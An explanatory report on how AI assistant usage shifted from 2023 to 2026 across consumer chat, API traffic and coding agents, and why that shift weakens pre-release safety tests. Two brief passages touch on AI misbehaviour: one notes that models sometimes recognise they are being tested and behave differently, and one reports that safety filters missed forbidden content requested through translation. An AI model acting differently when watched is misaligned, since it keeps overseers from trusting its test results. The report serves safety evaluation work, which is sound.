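# How the uses of AI assistants changed from 2023 to 2026, and what that does to safety tests

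## What does a usage study measure, and what has it to do with safety testing?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that generate text in response to text. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. By July 2025, about 700 million people were sending it 18 billion messages a week, according to *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). No staff could read that many messages, and most users would not want them to. Companies instead run usage studies, in which researchers sample users' requests, sort them into categories with a language model, and report each category's share of the sample. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, both publish such studies regularly, mostly to learn how AI affects work.

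The same figures matter for safety. Before releasing a model, a developer tests how often it misbehaves, and the result depends heavily on which requests the testers try. If people start asking for different things and the test stays the same, the result can become a less accurate estimate of how often users see the model misbehave.

### Three routes to a model

In consumer chat, the familiar way to use an AI assistant, a person opens ChatGPT or Claude.ai, types a question such as "does ice reduce pimples?", reads the answer and perhaps asks a follow-up. The person sees each response and decides what to do with it.

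API traffic consists of requests that software sends to a model through a programming interface (API). A company might write a program that sends every incoming email to Claude, asks it to pick one of six categories, and files the email accordingly. The program writes each request, and quite possibly nobody reads the answers. In the January report of its Economic Index, a series on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) put this kind of email sorting at 0.23% of its API sample. That sample covers only "first-party" traffic, which customers' software sends directly to Anthropic.

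An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a file system, a terminal or a browser. For example, when a programmer tells Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fix a broken feature, the agent might search the project's files, edit some of them, run the program, get an error and try again. A single run can depend on hundreds of these tool calls, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

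The boundaries between these routes are blurry. An agent that a company builds on the API shows up as API traffic, and the June report of the Economic Index (Anthropic, 2026) counts ordinary chat together with Cowork, a product in which Claude can work on its own for hours. The route still makes a large difference to how people work, even when they want the same result. In the June report, the median session that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, but contained a single human prompt in Claude Code.

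### From conversations to percentages

The results of a usage study depend on which conversations it samples. Chatterji and colleagues drew about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations at random, starting from May 2024, and picked one message from each. They left out users who had opted out of model training, users who gave their age as under 18, people who were not logged in, deleted conversations, banned accounts, and business, enterprise and education plans. OpenAI has since turned the study into a running series with 100,000 messages a month. On its page *Signals individual data* (2026), OpenAI warns that the series excludes enterprise accounts and Codex, its coding agent, and so probably understates business and technical use. The series' percentages therefore describe consumer chat rather than all use of OpenAI's models.

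Anthropic's January report is based on a million Claude.ai conversations and a million first-party API records from one week in November 2025. Each Claude.ai record is a whole conversation, but each API record is one prompt and its response, because nothing in an API request links it to earlier exchanges. Some of these pairs come from the middle of a longer session.

The next step is to remove personal details. OpenAI runs each message through Privacy Filter, an internal language model, before labelling it. In Anthropic's main tool, the model that summarises each conversation is instructed to leave out private information.

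Then a classifier, which is a language model given written instructions and a list of permitted answers, labels the remaining messages. The ChatGPT study used gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, for most of its labels. The model receives each sampled message with the ten messages before it, since a message can be meaningless alone. The study's example is "10 more", which makes sense only with the earlier request for cultural activities to do with teenagers. OpenAI has published the full instructions, which end with a direction not to carry out anything in the transcript, presumably so that the model labels a request like "rewrite this HR complaint" instead of doing the rewrite.

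In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) wanted to match conversations to nearly 20,000 descriptions of work tasks. That was too many for one list, so they arranged the tasks in a tree, and Claude worked down from a broad branch to a specific task for each conversation.

Researchers can check the accuracy of the labels only on conversations they are allowed to read. Chatterji and colleagues compared their classifiers with human judgement on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations whose users agreed to share them. For *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics, and their system put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real traffic is messier than either dataset, and the remaining errors matter a great deal when comparing different companies'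 figures.

In the last step, the researchers publish only totals. Handa and colleagues reported a task only if it appeared in at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts. OpenAI adds a random number to the count in each category and computes the shares from these noisy counts. It sets the amount of noise so that adding or removing any single message would barely change the odds of any published result, a guarantee called differential privacy.

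All of this assumes that the researchers know which categories they want. Clio, the system that Tamkin and colleagues describe, can also find categories without a preset list. Claude first extracts the topic of each conversation. Clio then converts the topics into lists of numbers, which are similar when the topics are similar, and uses them to group the conversations. Claude writes a title for each group and arranges the groups into a hierarchy. A run over 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $48.81. Anthropic renamed the tool Anthropic Insights in August 2026, and its researchers can now ask the tool their own questions about conversations, such as what type of guidance a person wants. Anthropic cautions that a badly worded question can sort conversations into misleading categories, and that the mistake is hard to catch when nobody can read the original conversations.

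A usage study produces a task mix, which is the share of traffic that each kind of request makes up. Shares are easy to misread as amounts. Between June 2024 and June 2025, the number of work-related ChatGPT messages more than tripled, yet their share of the total fell because other messages grew faster. A usage study also doesn't show what people do with the answers. Handa and colleagues could see that someone had asked for code, but not whether that person ran it, rewrote it or threw it away.

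### The label systems

OpenAI sorts messages into Asking, Doing and Expressing, according to what the user wants back. Asking means seeking information or advice. Doing means requesting that the assistant produce something, such as a draft, table or program, or perform a task. Expressing covers messages that do neither, such as a remark about the user's day. OpenAI also labels messages by topic and by whether they appear to be part of someone's job. The 24 detailed topic categories are grouped into seven broader ones, including Writing, Practical Guidance and Technical Help.

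Both companies use O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of the work done in each occupation. Anthropic matches conversations to individual task statements. OpenAI matches messages to 332 broader "intermediate work activities", which O\*NET groups into 41 general ones. Either way, the label describes the task but doesn't identify the person's job. A question about nutrition may come from a dietitian or from someone on a diet.

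Since its January 2026 report, Anthropic has also sorted conversations into work, coursework and personal use. In November 2025, 46% of Claude.ai conversations were for work, 19% for coursework and 35% for personal use.

Handa and colleagues introduced Anthropic's five interaction types, which describe how the user and the model divide the work. Two count as automation. In directive use, the user states a task and the model completes it with little back-and-forth. In a feedback loop, the model does the task and the user mainly reports what went wrong, for instance by pasting in the next error message. The other three count as augmentation: task iteration, where the user and model refine something together; learning, where the user wants an explanation; and validation, where the user has done the work and wants it checked. In November 2025, 3% of Claude.ai conversations fit neither class.

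A user might write, "The script for our monthly sales report stops with an IndexError. Please fix it." (An IndexError is a common programming fault in which a program looks for an item past the end of a list.) Going by the published definitions, each system should label this request roughly as follows.

| Label system | Possible labels | Label for this request |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, work | Part of work, or not | Part of work |
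| OpenAI, intent | Asking, Doing, Expressing | Doing |
| OpenAI, topic | 24 categories in seven groups | Computer programming, under Technical Help |
| O\*NET task | Nearly 20,000 task statements | Modifying software to correct errors |
| Anthropic, use case | Work, coursework, personal | Work |
| Anthropic, interaction type | Directive, feedback loop, task iteration, learning, validation | Directive, and so automation |

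Small changes put the request in different categories. If the user comes back with a second error message, the conversation becomes a feedback loop. If she asks why the error occurs, OpenAI classifies the request as Asking, and Anthropic classifies it as learning, which it doesn't count as automation. If a student had the same bug in a homework script, Anthropic would classify the request as coursework, and OpenAI would probably classify it as "not part of work".

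Feedback loops, which count as automation, look especially hard to tell apart from task iteration, which counts as augmentation. Anthropic's June report gives "edit this email…make it more casual" as an example of a feedback loop. Handa and colleagues give a marketing plan followed by "Good start, but can we add some concrete metrics?" as an example of task iteration. A reasonable person could classify the first as task iteration and the second as a feedback loop.

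Automation is also a poor measure of how much freedom the model has. In Anthropic's example, "Translate this paragraph into French", the user hands over the whole task, but the model has very little to decide. An agent told in one line to build a website gets the same directive label, but has hundreds of choices to make. How much the model decides probably matters more for safety than whether the task is automation or augmentation, and Anthropic now scores autonomy separately, from 1 to 5.

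### What a safety test measures

None of these labels records whether the model's response was acceptable, which is what safety tests check. In a pre-release safety test, testers give the new model a set of prompts or scenarios, and a person or, more often, another model grades each response. The failure rate is the share of responses that show a particular fault. If the grader finds the fault in 30 of 1,000 responses, the failure rate is 3%. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tracked 20 kinds of fault in OpenAI's models, from sexual content that the rules forbid to deceiving the user about the use of a tool. The grader, a version of GPT-5, read the conversation and marked only the final response.

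The 3% is a share of the test's prompts, and testers rarely choose prompts to resemble ordinary use. According to Williams and colleagues, testers across the industry write prompts by hand, generate them by machine or draw them from real traffic, and select them for being difficult, severe or adversarial. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts tests, for example, consist of real user prompts on which models have misbehaved before.

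Developers need hard, unusual prompts to learn how a model responds in situations that almost never occur but would be serious if they did. They also want to know which faults users will meet after release, and how often. A hand-picked set of prompts is poorly suited to measuring this, because its failure rate depends partly on how hard the testers made it, and it may contain no prompts for some new kind of use. Models also sometimes recognize that they are being tested and behave differently.

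The test distribution is the kinds of prompts in a safety test and the share of each. The deployment distribution is the kinds of requests that a released model receives and the share of each. Distribution shift is a difference between the two. Some of it is deliberate, as with the hard prompts, and some arises later because use changes while the test stays the same. OpenAI lists several things that can make past traffic a poor match for future use, including a more capable model, a major product change, a new tool, a world event and the season. Releasing a model can also change how people use it, since they try new things once they find that the model can do them.

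Usage studies are the main public evidence about deployment distributions. They can also reveal problems that nobody had thought to test for, since testing before release, as Tamkin and colleagues put it, is limited to "issues we think to look for". Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), a shorter account of the system Tamkin and colleagues describe, gives an example from monitoring live traffic. Clusters of real conversations showed that Anthropic's safety filters sometimes missed forbidden content when a user asked Claude to translate it.

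The studies are a limited guide for testers because most of their categories were designed to describe the economy. A category such as "modifying software to correct errors" covers both a one-line fix in a chat window and an agent with permission to change a company's files. A usage study can show that this category has grown, but measuring how often a model fails within it requires a test with prompts of that kind.

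Suppose testers wrote their prompts when most people typed single questions into a chat window, and the model they are about to release will spend much of its time editing code, running programs and answering requests from other software. The failure rate they measured with those prompts may still be right for single questions, but it is unclear how much anyone can infer from it about the other uses.

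## How has consumer chat changed since 2023?

OpenAI's published figures on what people ask ChatGPT start in May 2024, and Anthropic's Economic Index starts in January 2025. For 2023, the main public evidence is chat logs that outside researchers collected. The people in those logs were probably not typical users, so it is harder to tell how much ordinary use has changed since then.

### The public logs of 2023

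WildChat is a public log of conversations with a chatbot on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Visitors could use OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for free if they agreed to share their conversations. The first release covers April 2023 to May 2024, and a later one, WildChat-4.8M, continues to July 2025. LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public log, holds a million conversations from 2023 with 25 models, collected on websites where anyone could try out chatbots and compare their answers.

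Conversations in WildChat-4.8M were short, averaging 1.7 turns, where a turn is one prompt and its response (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026, *Bowling with ChatGPT*). Nearly 95% of users had only one conversation. The true figure may be somewhat lower, because WildChat identifies users by a scrambled version of their internet address and counts anyone who changes networks as a new user.

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) used a language model to label what WildChat users wanted. In the log's first days, quick factual questions made up 32% of conversations, text generation 23%, and more involved research another 23%. Among people who used the site on ten days or fewer, creative writing was 21.6% of conversations and programming 14.5%.

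Hicke and Tomlinson then made the same measurements on Bing Copilot, the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine, for April to September 2024. Among its occasional users, creative writing made up only 3.5% of conversations and programming 5.1%, while questions about travel were about five times as common as on WildChat. The heaviest Copilot users were more like WildChat users. For subject matter, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two groups have the same mix of conversations and grows as the mixes differ, was 0.28 between WildChat and occasional Copilot users, and 0.19 between WildChat and Copilot users active on 26 days or more. Hicke and Tomlinson suspect that the Hugging Face site attracted expert users.

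The later months of WildChat contain huge batches of prompts with identical templates, for jobs such as translation, which seem to come from software rather than from people chatting. Hicke and Tomlinson therefore dropped everything from September 2024 onwards.

Programming accounted for 14.5% of use in WildChat and 4.2% in OpenAI's later study of ChatGPT. A good part of that gap probably existed in 2023 already, given who was using WildChat, so the two figures don't show that coding collapsed.

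Trends in the logs aren't much safer to generalize from. By August 2024, text generation had grown from 23% to 55% of WildChat conversations, and quick factual questions had fallen from 32% to 17%. Over six months of Copilot logs, factual questions also fell, from 62% to 49%, and text generation rose from 6% to 12%. But involved research became more common on Copilot, while its share on WildChat halved. On ChatGPT, which has far more users than either, writing's share soon began to fall.

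### ChatGPT from mid-2024 to mid-2025

The random sample that Chatterji and colleagues drew from consumer ChatGPT is a much better guide to ordinary use. Their main finding, from data running to June 2025, was that people increasingly used ChatGPT for things other than work. They estimated daily message counts by combining OpenAI's exact totals with the shares in their sample.

| Daily messages | June 2024 | June 2025 | Growth |
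|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 213 million (47%) | 716 million (27%) | 3.4 times |
| Not work | 238 million (53%) | 1,911 million (73%) | 8.0 times |
| All | 451 million | 2,627 million | 5.8 times |

Work messages thus became a smaller share of traffic even as their daily number grew by 503 million, and this matters for safety. Suppose a model had a fault that appeared in one of every 10,000 work messages and nowhere else. Over the year, the failure rate across all traffic would have fallen from 0.47 to 0.27 per 10,000 messages, which looks like an improvement, but users would have gone from running into the fault about 21,000 times a day to about 72,000.

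Three topics accounted for nearly 80% of messages. Practical Guidance, which covers tutoring, how-to advice, ideas and health, stayed at about 29%. Seeking Information grew from 14% in July 2024 to 24% a year later, and Writing fell from 36% to 24%. A request counts as Practical Guidance rather than Seeking Information if the answer should depend on who is asking. In the study's example, asking for the Boston Marathon's qualifying times is Seeking Information, and asking for a training plan that fits your fitness is Practical Guidance.

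Many requests within these topics were modest. In about two thirds of Writing messages, users asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or otherwise work on text they had supplied. Tutoring and teaching made up 10.2% of all messages.

Technical Help fell from 12% of all messages to around 5%, and from 18% of work messages to just over 10%. Over the whole sample, computer programming accounted for 4.2% of messages, mathematical calculation for 3% and data analysis for 0.4%. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programmers may have been moving to the API, AI features inside code editors, and coding agents such as Codex. They didn't test this explanation, but it is plausible.

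Technical use of ChatGPT seems to have more than doubled between mid-2024 and mid-2025, even though its share of messages fell. Twelve percent of the daily total in mid-2024 is about 54 million messages, and 5% of the total a year later is about 131 million. The calculation is rough because the dates of the shares and the totals don't match exactly. If programmers were leaving for other tools, new users or heavier use more than made up for the loss.

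Over the full period, 49% of messages were classified by intent as Asking, 40% as Doing and 11% as Expressing. In July 2024, Asking and Doing were level, and Expressing was just under 8%. By late June 2025, Asking had risen to 51.6% and Expressing to 13.8%, while Doing had fallen to 34.6%. Among work messages, 56% were Doing, mostly writing, so one would expect Doing's share to fall as work's share did.

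### ChatGPT since mid-2025

In February 2026, OpenAI (2026) introduced Signals, a running series that continues this study. The October 2026 version covers July 2024 to September 2026, with a million messages per month, and uses the same classifier instructions as the 2025 study. Rijo (2026) examined all 24 of its data files in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*. The table compares his figures with those of the original study.

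| Share of ChatGPT messages | 2025 study, mid-2024 | 2025 study, mid-2025 | Signals, July 2024 | Signals, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not work | 53% | 73% | 48.4% | 67.8% |
| Writing | 36% | 24% | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Practical Guidance | 29% | 29% | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Technical Help | 12% | about 5% | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Multimedia | 2% | just over 7% | 2.0% | 8.8% |

The non-work share of ChatGPT use may have hardly changed since mid-2025. The figures of 73% for that time and 67.8% later come from two series that can't be compared directly, because OpenAI enlarged the sample and restated the earlier months, as Rijo (2026) points out in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*. For mid-2024, the new series is almost five points lower than the old one. If the gap was similar a year later, the old 73% corresponds to roughly 68% in the new series, close to the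 later 67.8%.

The other rows suggest something similar. Writing fell by 12 points over one year in the original study and by just under 13 points over more than two years in Signals. Most of the shift away from work and writing seems to have happened by the middle of 2025. This roughly fits OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026), which describes the balance between work and other use as in line with past trends.

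The original study may also have overstated the growth in searching for information. *ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026) reports a smaller increase than the earlier data showed, with such requests now making up about one in five consumer messages, roughly level with writing.

Multimedia, which includes making and analysing images, is the clearest case of continued growth. Its share of messages jumped in April 2025, when OpenAI added new image generation to ChatGPT, and stayed high afterwards. OpenAI released another image tool, ChatGPT Images 2.0, in April 2026. In the second quarter of that year, multimedia accounted for 7.8% of messages worldwide and more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). A product release can evidently change the task mix within weeks.

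The evidence in that August post doesn't establish a broader shift in consumer chat from asking ChatGPT questions to handing it tasks, though the post's title suggests one. OpenAI found that Doing was more than twice as common in work messages as in other messages, but this compares two kinds of use at one time. A year earlier, Chatterji and colleagues measured a trend in the opposite direction. People may well be handing over more tasks in Codex or in company accounts, but Signals excludes both.

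Even at work, people increasingly use consumer ChatGPT for advice, at least in the United States. In October, OpenAI released data on 165 kinds of work activity with *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026). Rijo (2026), in *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions*, found that making decisions was the most common work use among Americans, at 21.6% of requests. Giving advice rose from 5.5% to 9.0% in a year, while computer tasks fell to 6.7%. In its May update, OpenAI said that users were probably moving technical work to Codex, the same explanation Chatterji and colleagues gave for the earlier fall.

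### How personal have the conversations become?

The "not work" label covers homework, recipes and football scores as well as grief and illness, so a rise in non-work use doesn't by itself mean that people confide in ChatGPT more. In the 2025 study, only 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% were games and role play.

Karnam and colleagues paid 300 ChatGPT users in the United States and four European countries to donate their full chat histories, which EU data protection law entitles people to request. The histories contained about 138,000 conversations from December 2022 to January 2026, with an average of six turns each, compared with 1.7 in WildChat. Health was the most common topic, at 10.1% of conversations, followed by finance at 9.4%, role play at 6.4% and mental health at 5.7%.

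Programming made up a 52% smaller share of conversations on GPT-4o, released in May 2024, than of those on GPT-3.5, ChatGPT's early default model. Mathematics' share was 36% smaller, while health's was 33% larger, mental health's 19% larger and role play's 186% larger. These changes are relative to each topic's earlier share, so the large figure for role play partly reflects a small starting point. This comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the model from the effect of time.

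The researchers also had GPT-4o label whether the user treated ChatGPT as an assistant, an adviser or a companion. Between May 2024 and mid-2025, the share of participants who treated it as a companion at least once a month rose from around 40% to nearly 70%. Companion turns were still a small part of the average participant's use, rising from 5.7% to 9.1% of their turns. Role play was the most common topic in companion conversations.

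ChatGPT often ends a response by offering to do more or by asking a question, and users now take up these suggestions more often. The share of multi-turn conversations in which the participant took up at least one rose from about 11% to almost 50%. In those conversations, the model partly determines the user's next message, so the same person might have sent different messages to a different model.

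The 300 participants were heavy users, each with at least 100 conversations, and the topic labels were right for only 70% of the conversations that the researchers checked by hand. These limitations may partly explain why OpenAI's figures for role play are lower, as may the fact that one study counted conversations and the other messages. On health, though, Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* found nearly the same result with a much larger panel. It covers 3.4 million conversations that Americans shared between July 2025 and June 2026. About one in ten was mainly about health and medicine, the largest of 28 subjects. Participants in both projects agreed to share their conversations, and people with the most sensitive histories may well have declined, so the real share could be higher.

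### New people or new habits?

The task mix can change because existing users start asking for different things or because new users arrive with different needs. Researchers have found evidence for both.

Hicke and Tomlinson followed about 12,000 Bing Copilot users from what was probably their first conversation. Individual users changed little. Changes in the population as a whole were about three times as large as those within individual users, and differences between heavy and light users were about ten times as large. People who started later behaved differently from the beginning.

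Chatterji and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion about ChatGPT. They grouped users by when they had signed up, and found that the non-work share of the earliest group's messages rose almost exactly in step with the share for everyone, so new users can't be the main explanation. Age doesn't explain the rise either. Users under 26 sent fewer work-related messages than most older users, and the user base has been getting older, which on its own should have raised the work share. Rijo found that the share of requests from people aged 18 to 24 fell from 39.3% in July 2024 to 30.6% in September 2026.

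The two findings are compatible, because a group's mix of messages can change without any member asking for different kinds of things. Imagine a group in which half the messages come from people who use ChatGPT only for work and half from people who never use it for work. If the non-work users start sending three times as many messages, the group's non-work share rises from 50% to 75%. Chatterji and colleagues found that messages per user grew in every sign-up group. Their published figures don't show how much of the shift came from some users increasing their messages more than others and how much from people finding new uses.

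Some newer evidence suggests that individuals do use assistants for more kinds of task over time. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at first, and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The second figure is less informative because it counts every kind of task a person has ever tried, so it can only go up. Karnam and colleagues used a better measure, Shannon diversity, which rises when a person's conversations spread more evenly over more topics. It rose from about 1.0 in May 2024 to 1.7 in mid-2025. If they used natural logarithms, that is like going from fewer than three equally common topics to between five and six. Part of the increase could come from people chatting more, since more conversations give a person more chances to touch on a rare topic.

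Long-standing users probably account for much of ChatGPT's move away from work, through some mix of new uses and heavier personal use. Newcomers appear to matter more on Claude.ai. Anthropic found that in February 2026, people who had signed up a year earlier used Claude.ai for personal matters in 38% of their conversations, compared with 44% for the newest users. People in the earlier group who found Claude less useful may have left by then, so the comparison doesn't show how a typical person's use changes over time.

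### Claude.ai

Coding has always made up a much larger share of use on Claude.ai than on ChatGPT, partly because the two attract different users. Anthropic reports that computer and mathematical tasks, an O\*NET category that is mostly coding, peaked at 40% of Claude.ai conversations in March 2025 and had fallen to 34% by November. Educational tasks, mainly help with coursework and teaching materials, rose from 9% in January 2025 to 15% in November.

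Claude.ai conversations covered a wider range of tasks in February 2026 than in November 2025. The ten most common tasks made up 19% of conversations, down from 24%. Anthropic attributes this partly to coding work moving to the API, largely through Claude Code. That may be true of some of the most common coding tasks, but computer and mathematical tasks as a whole still made up 35% of conversations, about the same as in November, so the move did not reduce coding's overall share of Claude.ai over those three months.

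Personal use grew from 35% to 42% of Claude.ai conversations over the same three months, while coursework fell from 19% to 12%. Work made up about 46% in both samples, whereas on ChatGPT its share fell as personal use grew.

It is unclear how much of this will last. Anthropic points out that students in some countries were on winter break during its sample week in February. Rutgers University found that schoolwork questions on ChatGPT fell by half over the American winter break. Most American students are back in class by February, however, so the break can explain only part of the drop. Anthropic's other explanation is that many new, more casual users arrived from around February. There were more simple questions about topics such as sports results and the weather, and the average US wage for the kinds of work people brought to Claude.ai fell from $49.30 to $47.90 an hour.

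For its June report, Anthropic sampled conversations continuously and found that personal use varied with the day of the week, from around 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Weekend conversations involved fewer business letters and slide decks, and more emotional support, medical questions and investment advice. The gap between weekdays and weekends is about twice as large as the change between November and February. If traffic is equal every day, the weekly average is about 39%, slightly below February's 42%. The June figures include Cowork as well as chat, so they don't show that personal use fell, but they give no sign of a continuing rise.

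Some topics also peaked suddenly. On April 14, the day before the US tax deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A safety test that drew its prompts from the wrong week would contain hardly any conversations about tax.

The way people work with Claude.ai has changed less steadily than the topics. Directive use rose from 27% of conversations in January 2025 to 39% in August, when automation overtook augmentation for the first time in the series. By November, directive use had fallen to 32%, and augmentation led again by 52% to 45%. Augmentation rose slightly further in February.

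Anthropic suggested that the August rise in directive use reflected better models and users' growing familiarity with them. To explain the reversal, it pointed to new features, such as file creation and memory, that may have encouraged people to work more closely with Claude. Both explanations are reasonable, but more capable products could either increase or decrease directive use, and nobody predicted the reversal. If the trend from January to August had continued, most Claude.ai conversations would have been directive by early 2026.

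In June, Anthropic added a measure of what people take away from a conversation, which none of these other measures shows. Its classifier found some kind of output in 93% of chat and Cowork conversations. Explanations were the most common, at 17%, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%. Personal conversations most often produced explanations (25%) and recommendations (22%), and only 6% produced a document. Work conversations most often produced documents and reports (20%), well ahead of explanations and email drafts.

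Code and other technical work, such as apps and scripts, made up about a sixth of the outputs. In February, computer and mathematical tasks accounted for 35% of conversations, but tasks and outputs measure different things, so the lower figure doesn't mean that coding had halved. A programmer who asks why a script keeps crashing has a coding task but may come away with an explanation. Still, consumer chat did not turn into coding. Even at Anthropic, where coding is the most common use, most people who open the chat app or Cowork leave with something to read, send or act on.

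## How does API traffic differ from consumer chat?

Anthropic first published figures on its API traffic in September 2025, so the public record is shorter than for chat.

### What a program sends

An online shop that gets 5,000 customer emails a day might use Claude to answer them. A programmer writes a page of instructions once, with the shop's returns policy, the tone to use and a list of things the model must never promise. For each email, a program builds a request from these instructions, the email and the customer's order record from a database. It then sends Claude's answer to the customer or queues it for an employee to check.

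These 5,000 requests share most of their text, unlike the prompts that 5,000 people would type into a chat window. If the returns policy is badly worded, Claude may make the same mistake in every email about returns. A person who got a strange answer in chat could ask again, but the program passes the answer on. If Claude responds with a question for the shop's staff, the program may email it to the customer.

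API customers also pay for every token (a piece of text about the length of a short word) that the model reads or writes, so they have a reason to send only the information a task needs. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) found that across O\*NET tasks, a 1% longer input went with a 0.38% longer output. A task with twice as much input as another typically had only about 30% more output.

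The tasks businesses give to Claude may depend partly on how easily it can get the information it needs. Code usually sits in one place where software can read it, but a good sales strategy for an important client may depend on things that only the account manager knows.

Having no person in the exchange may also affect how well the model does. Anthropic (2026) used data from November 2025 to estimate the task length, measured by how long a human would take, at which Claude's success rate fell to 50%. It was about 3.5 hours for API traffic and about 19 hours for Claude.ai, where users can split a task into steps and correct Claude along the way. The gap is only a rough guide to how much the human helps, because Claude itself judged which attempts had succeeded and people may bring different tasks to chat.

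### The comparison of August 2025

Appel and colleagues sampled a million API records from August 2025, from customers who made up roughly half of Anthropic's first-party API use. Appel and colleagues labelled these records with the same set of O\*NET tasks that they used for a sample of Claude.ai conversations from that month.

| O\*NET category | Claude.ai | API |
|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 36% | 44% |
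| Office and administrative | 8% | 10% |
| Education and library | 12% | 4% |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 8% | 5% |
| Life, physical and social science | 7% | 7% |
| Sales | 2% | 4% |

Coding was the most common use in both API traffic and consumer chat. Education had the largest relative difference among these categories. It was more common in chat, presumably because students mostly type their own questions. Writing, much of which falls under arts and media, was also more common in chat.

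A second set of labels, which Claude created from the records themselves, shows more clearly what the programs were doing. The 15 largest groups made up about half of API traffic, and most of those groups were kinds of coding. Fixing technical problems in software accounted for 6.1% of records, work on the visible parts of web applications for 6.0%, and building, configuring or evaluating AI systems for 5.2%. Marketing, business and journalistic writing made up 4.7%, and processing business and recruitment data 1.9%. That last group could well include software that sorts job applications. If so, Claude's answers would most affect the applicants, who never see them.

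API and consumer chat traffic differed much more in how people used the model than in what they used it for. Appel and colleagues classified 77% of API records as automation and 12% as augmentation. On Claude.ai, the two were almost equally common.

The choice of tasks can't explain most of this gap. Automation was more common than augmentation in 97.9% of O\*NET tasks in the API, but in only 47% on Claude.ai. In chat, people evidently work with Claude on many tasks that businesses hand over to it completely.

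The 97.9% is probably a little too high. Anthropic hides small counts to protect privacy, and this analysis treated them as zero. Augmentation was rare in the API and spread over three interaction types, so its counts were more likely to be hidden. Each API record also covers a single exchange and leaves out any follow-up, so some joint work may look like a task handed over.

### What grew by February 2026

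Computer and mathematical tasks rose from 44% of API records in August 2025 to 46% in November. Office and administrative tasks grew faster, from 10% to 13%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that businesses were automating more routine office work, such as managing email, processing documents, keeping customer records and scheduling.

API traffic also became more concentrated. The ten most common O\*NET tasks made up 28% of records in August, 32% in November and 33% in February 2026. In November, the most common task, modifying software to correct errors, accounted for one in ten API records, compared with 6% of Claude.ai conversations. By February, testers who wrote prompts for just the ten most common tasks would have covered only a third of API traffic and less than a fifth of Claude.ai's.

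In its March 2026 report, Anthropic picked out two groups of API workflows whose shares had at least doubled since November:

- **Sales and outreach.** Programs research whether a company is a promising customer, add details to customer records, prepare sales material and draft emails to people who haven't been in contact before.
- **Trading and market operations.** Programs monitor markets or an investor's holdings, propose specific investments and keep traders informed about market conditions.

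Both groups may still be small. Anthropic found them by looking for O\*NET tasks that appeared at least 300 times in the new sample and had at least doubled. Three hundred records are 0.03% of a sample of a million. A few large customers switching on new software could double a task of that size, so these increases may be weak evidence about businesses in general.

Rare tasks, such as advice on what to buy, can still matter for safety, because a bad suggestion could cost someone a lot of money, particularly if a program acts on it immediately. But a test that used a random sample of 1,000 API records would include, on average, less than one example of a task that makes up 0.03% of API traffic.

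API customers are also more selective about which model they use. In February, Opus was Anthropic's most capable class of model and cost the most per token. For every extra $10 in the hourly wage of the job that a task belongs to, the share of requests going to Opus rose by 2.8 percentage points in the API, about twice as much as on Claude.ai. Two models from the same company can therefore receive quite different requests, so a task mix measured across all of Anthropic's API traffic could be a poor guide to what users will ask of any one model.

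API traffic also includes personal use. In its June report, Anthropic found that personal use made up a smaller share of API traffic than of chat, but rose at weekends in both. Some programs evidently pass on what people type in their free time, and some people write software for their own projects.

### Has coding moved from chat to the API?

Anthropic describes coding as moving to the API, and this shift should show up in its API sample, which includes requests from Claude Code. According to the March report, Claude Code requests made up a large share of the sample by February. *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (2026), a review of coding agents, puts computer and mathematical tasks at nearly half of API traffic that month.

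The share of these tasks on Claude.ai barely changed between November and February, but the two figures use different versions of the O\*NET occupation codes, as Anthropic mentions in a footnote. They therefore don't show that coding held steady, which would contradict Anthropic's account. In the same report, Anthropic says that since August, the category's share had fallen by 18% on Claude.ai and risen by 14% in the API. Applying these changes to the August figures gives about 30% of Claude.ai conversations and 50% of API records. If Anthropic calculated the changes with one set of codes, as seems likely, coding's share of Claude.ai did fall after November.

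As on ChatGPT, the share of coding conversations could have fallen without programmers leaving. If the number of coding conversations had stayed level while total conversations grew by 22%, the share would still have fallen by 18%. The casual users who joined around February probably account for some of the fall.

It is also hard to tell how many people are behind the rise in coding's share of API traffic. A programmer who switches from chat to Claude Code may replace one conversation with hundreds of API records, because the agent sends a new request at each step. A fairly small number of heavy users could therefore raise that share considerably.

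It still seems likely that many programmers switched. Claude Code can edit and run code directly, while people using an ordinary chat have to copy code back and forth. OpenAI gives a similar explanation for the falling share of technical requests on ChatGPT. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published figures that follow the same programmers from one product to the other, which would be the most direct way to measure how many switched.

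More coding requests now come from agents, whether or not the same people moved from chat. Testers can't use prompts taken from chat to see what Claude does after its own edit breaks a program.

### The fall in API automation

Automation "decreased sharply" in the API data for February 2026, according to the March report, whose main text gives no cause. More use of Claude Code would be expected to keep API automation high. In an earlier study of coding, Anthropic classified 79% of Claude Code conversations as automation, compared with 49% on Claude.ai.

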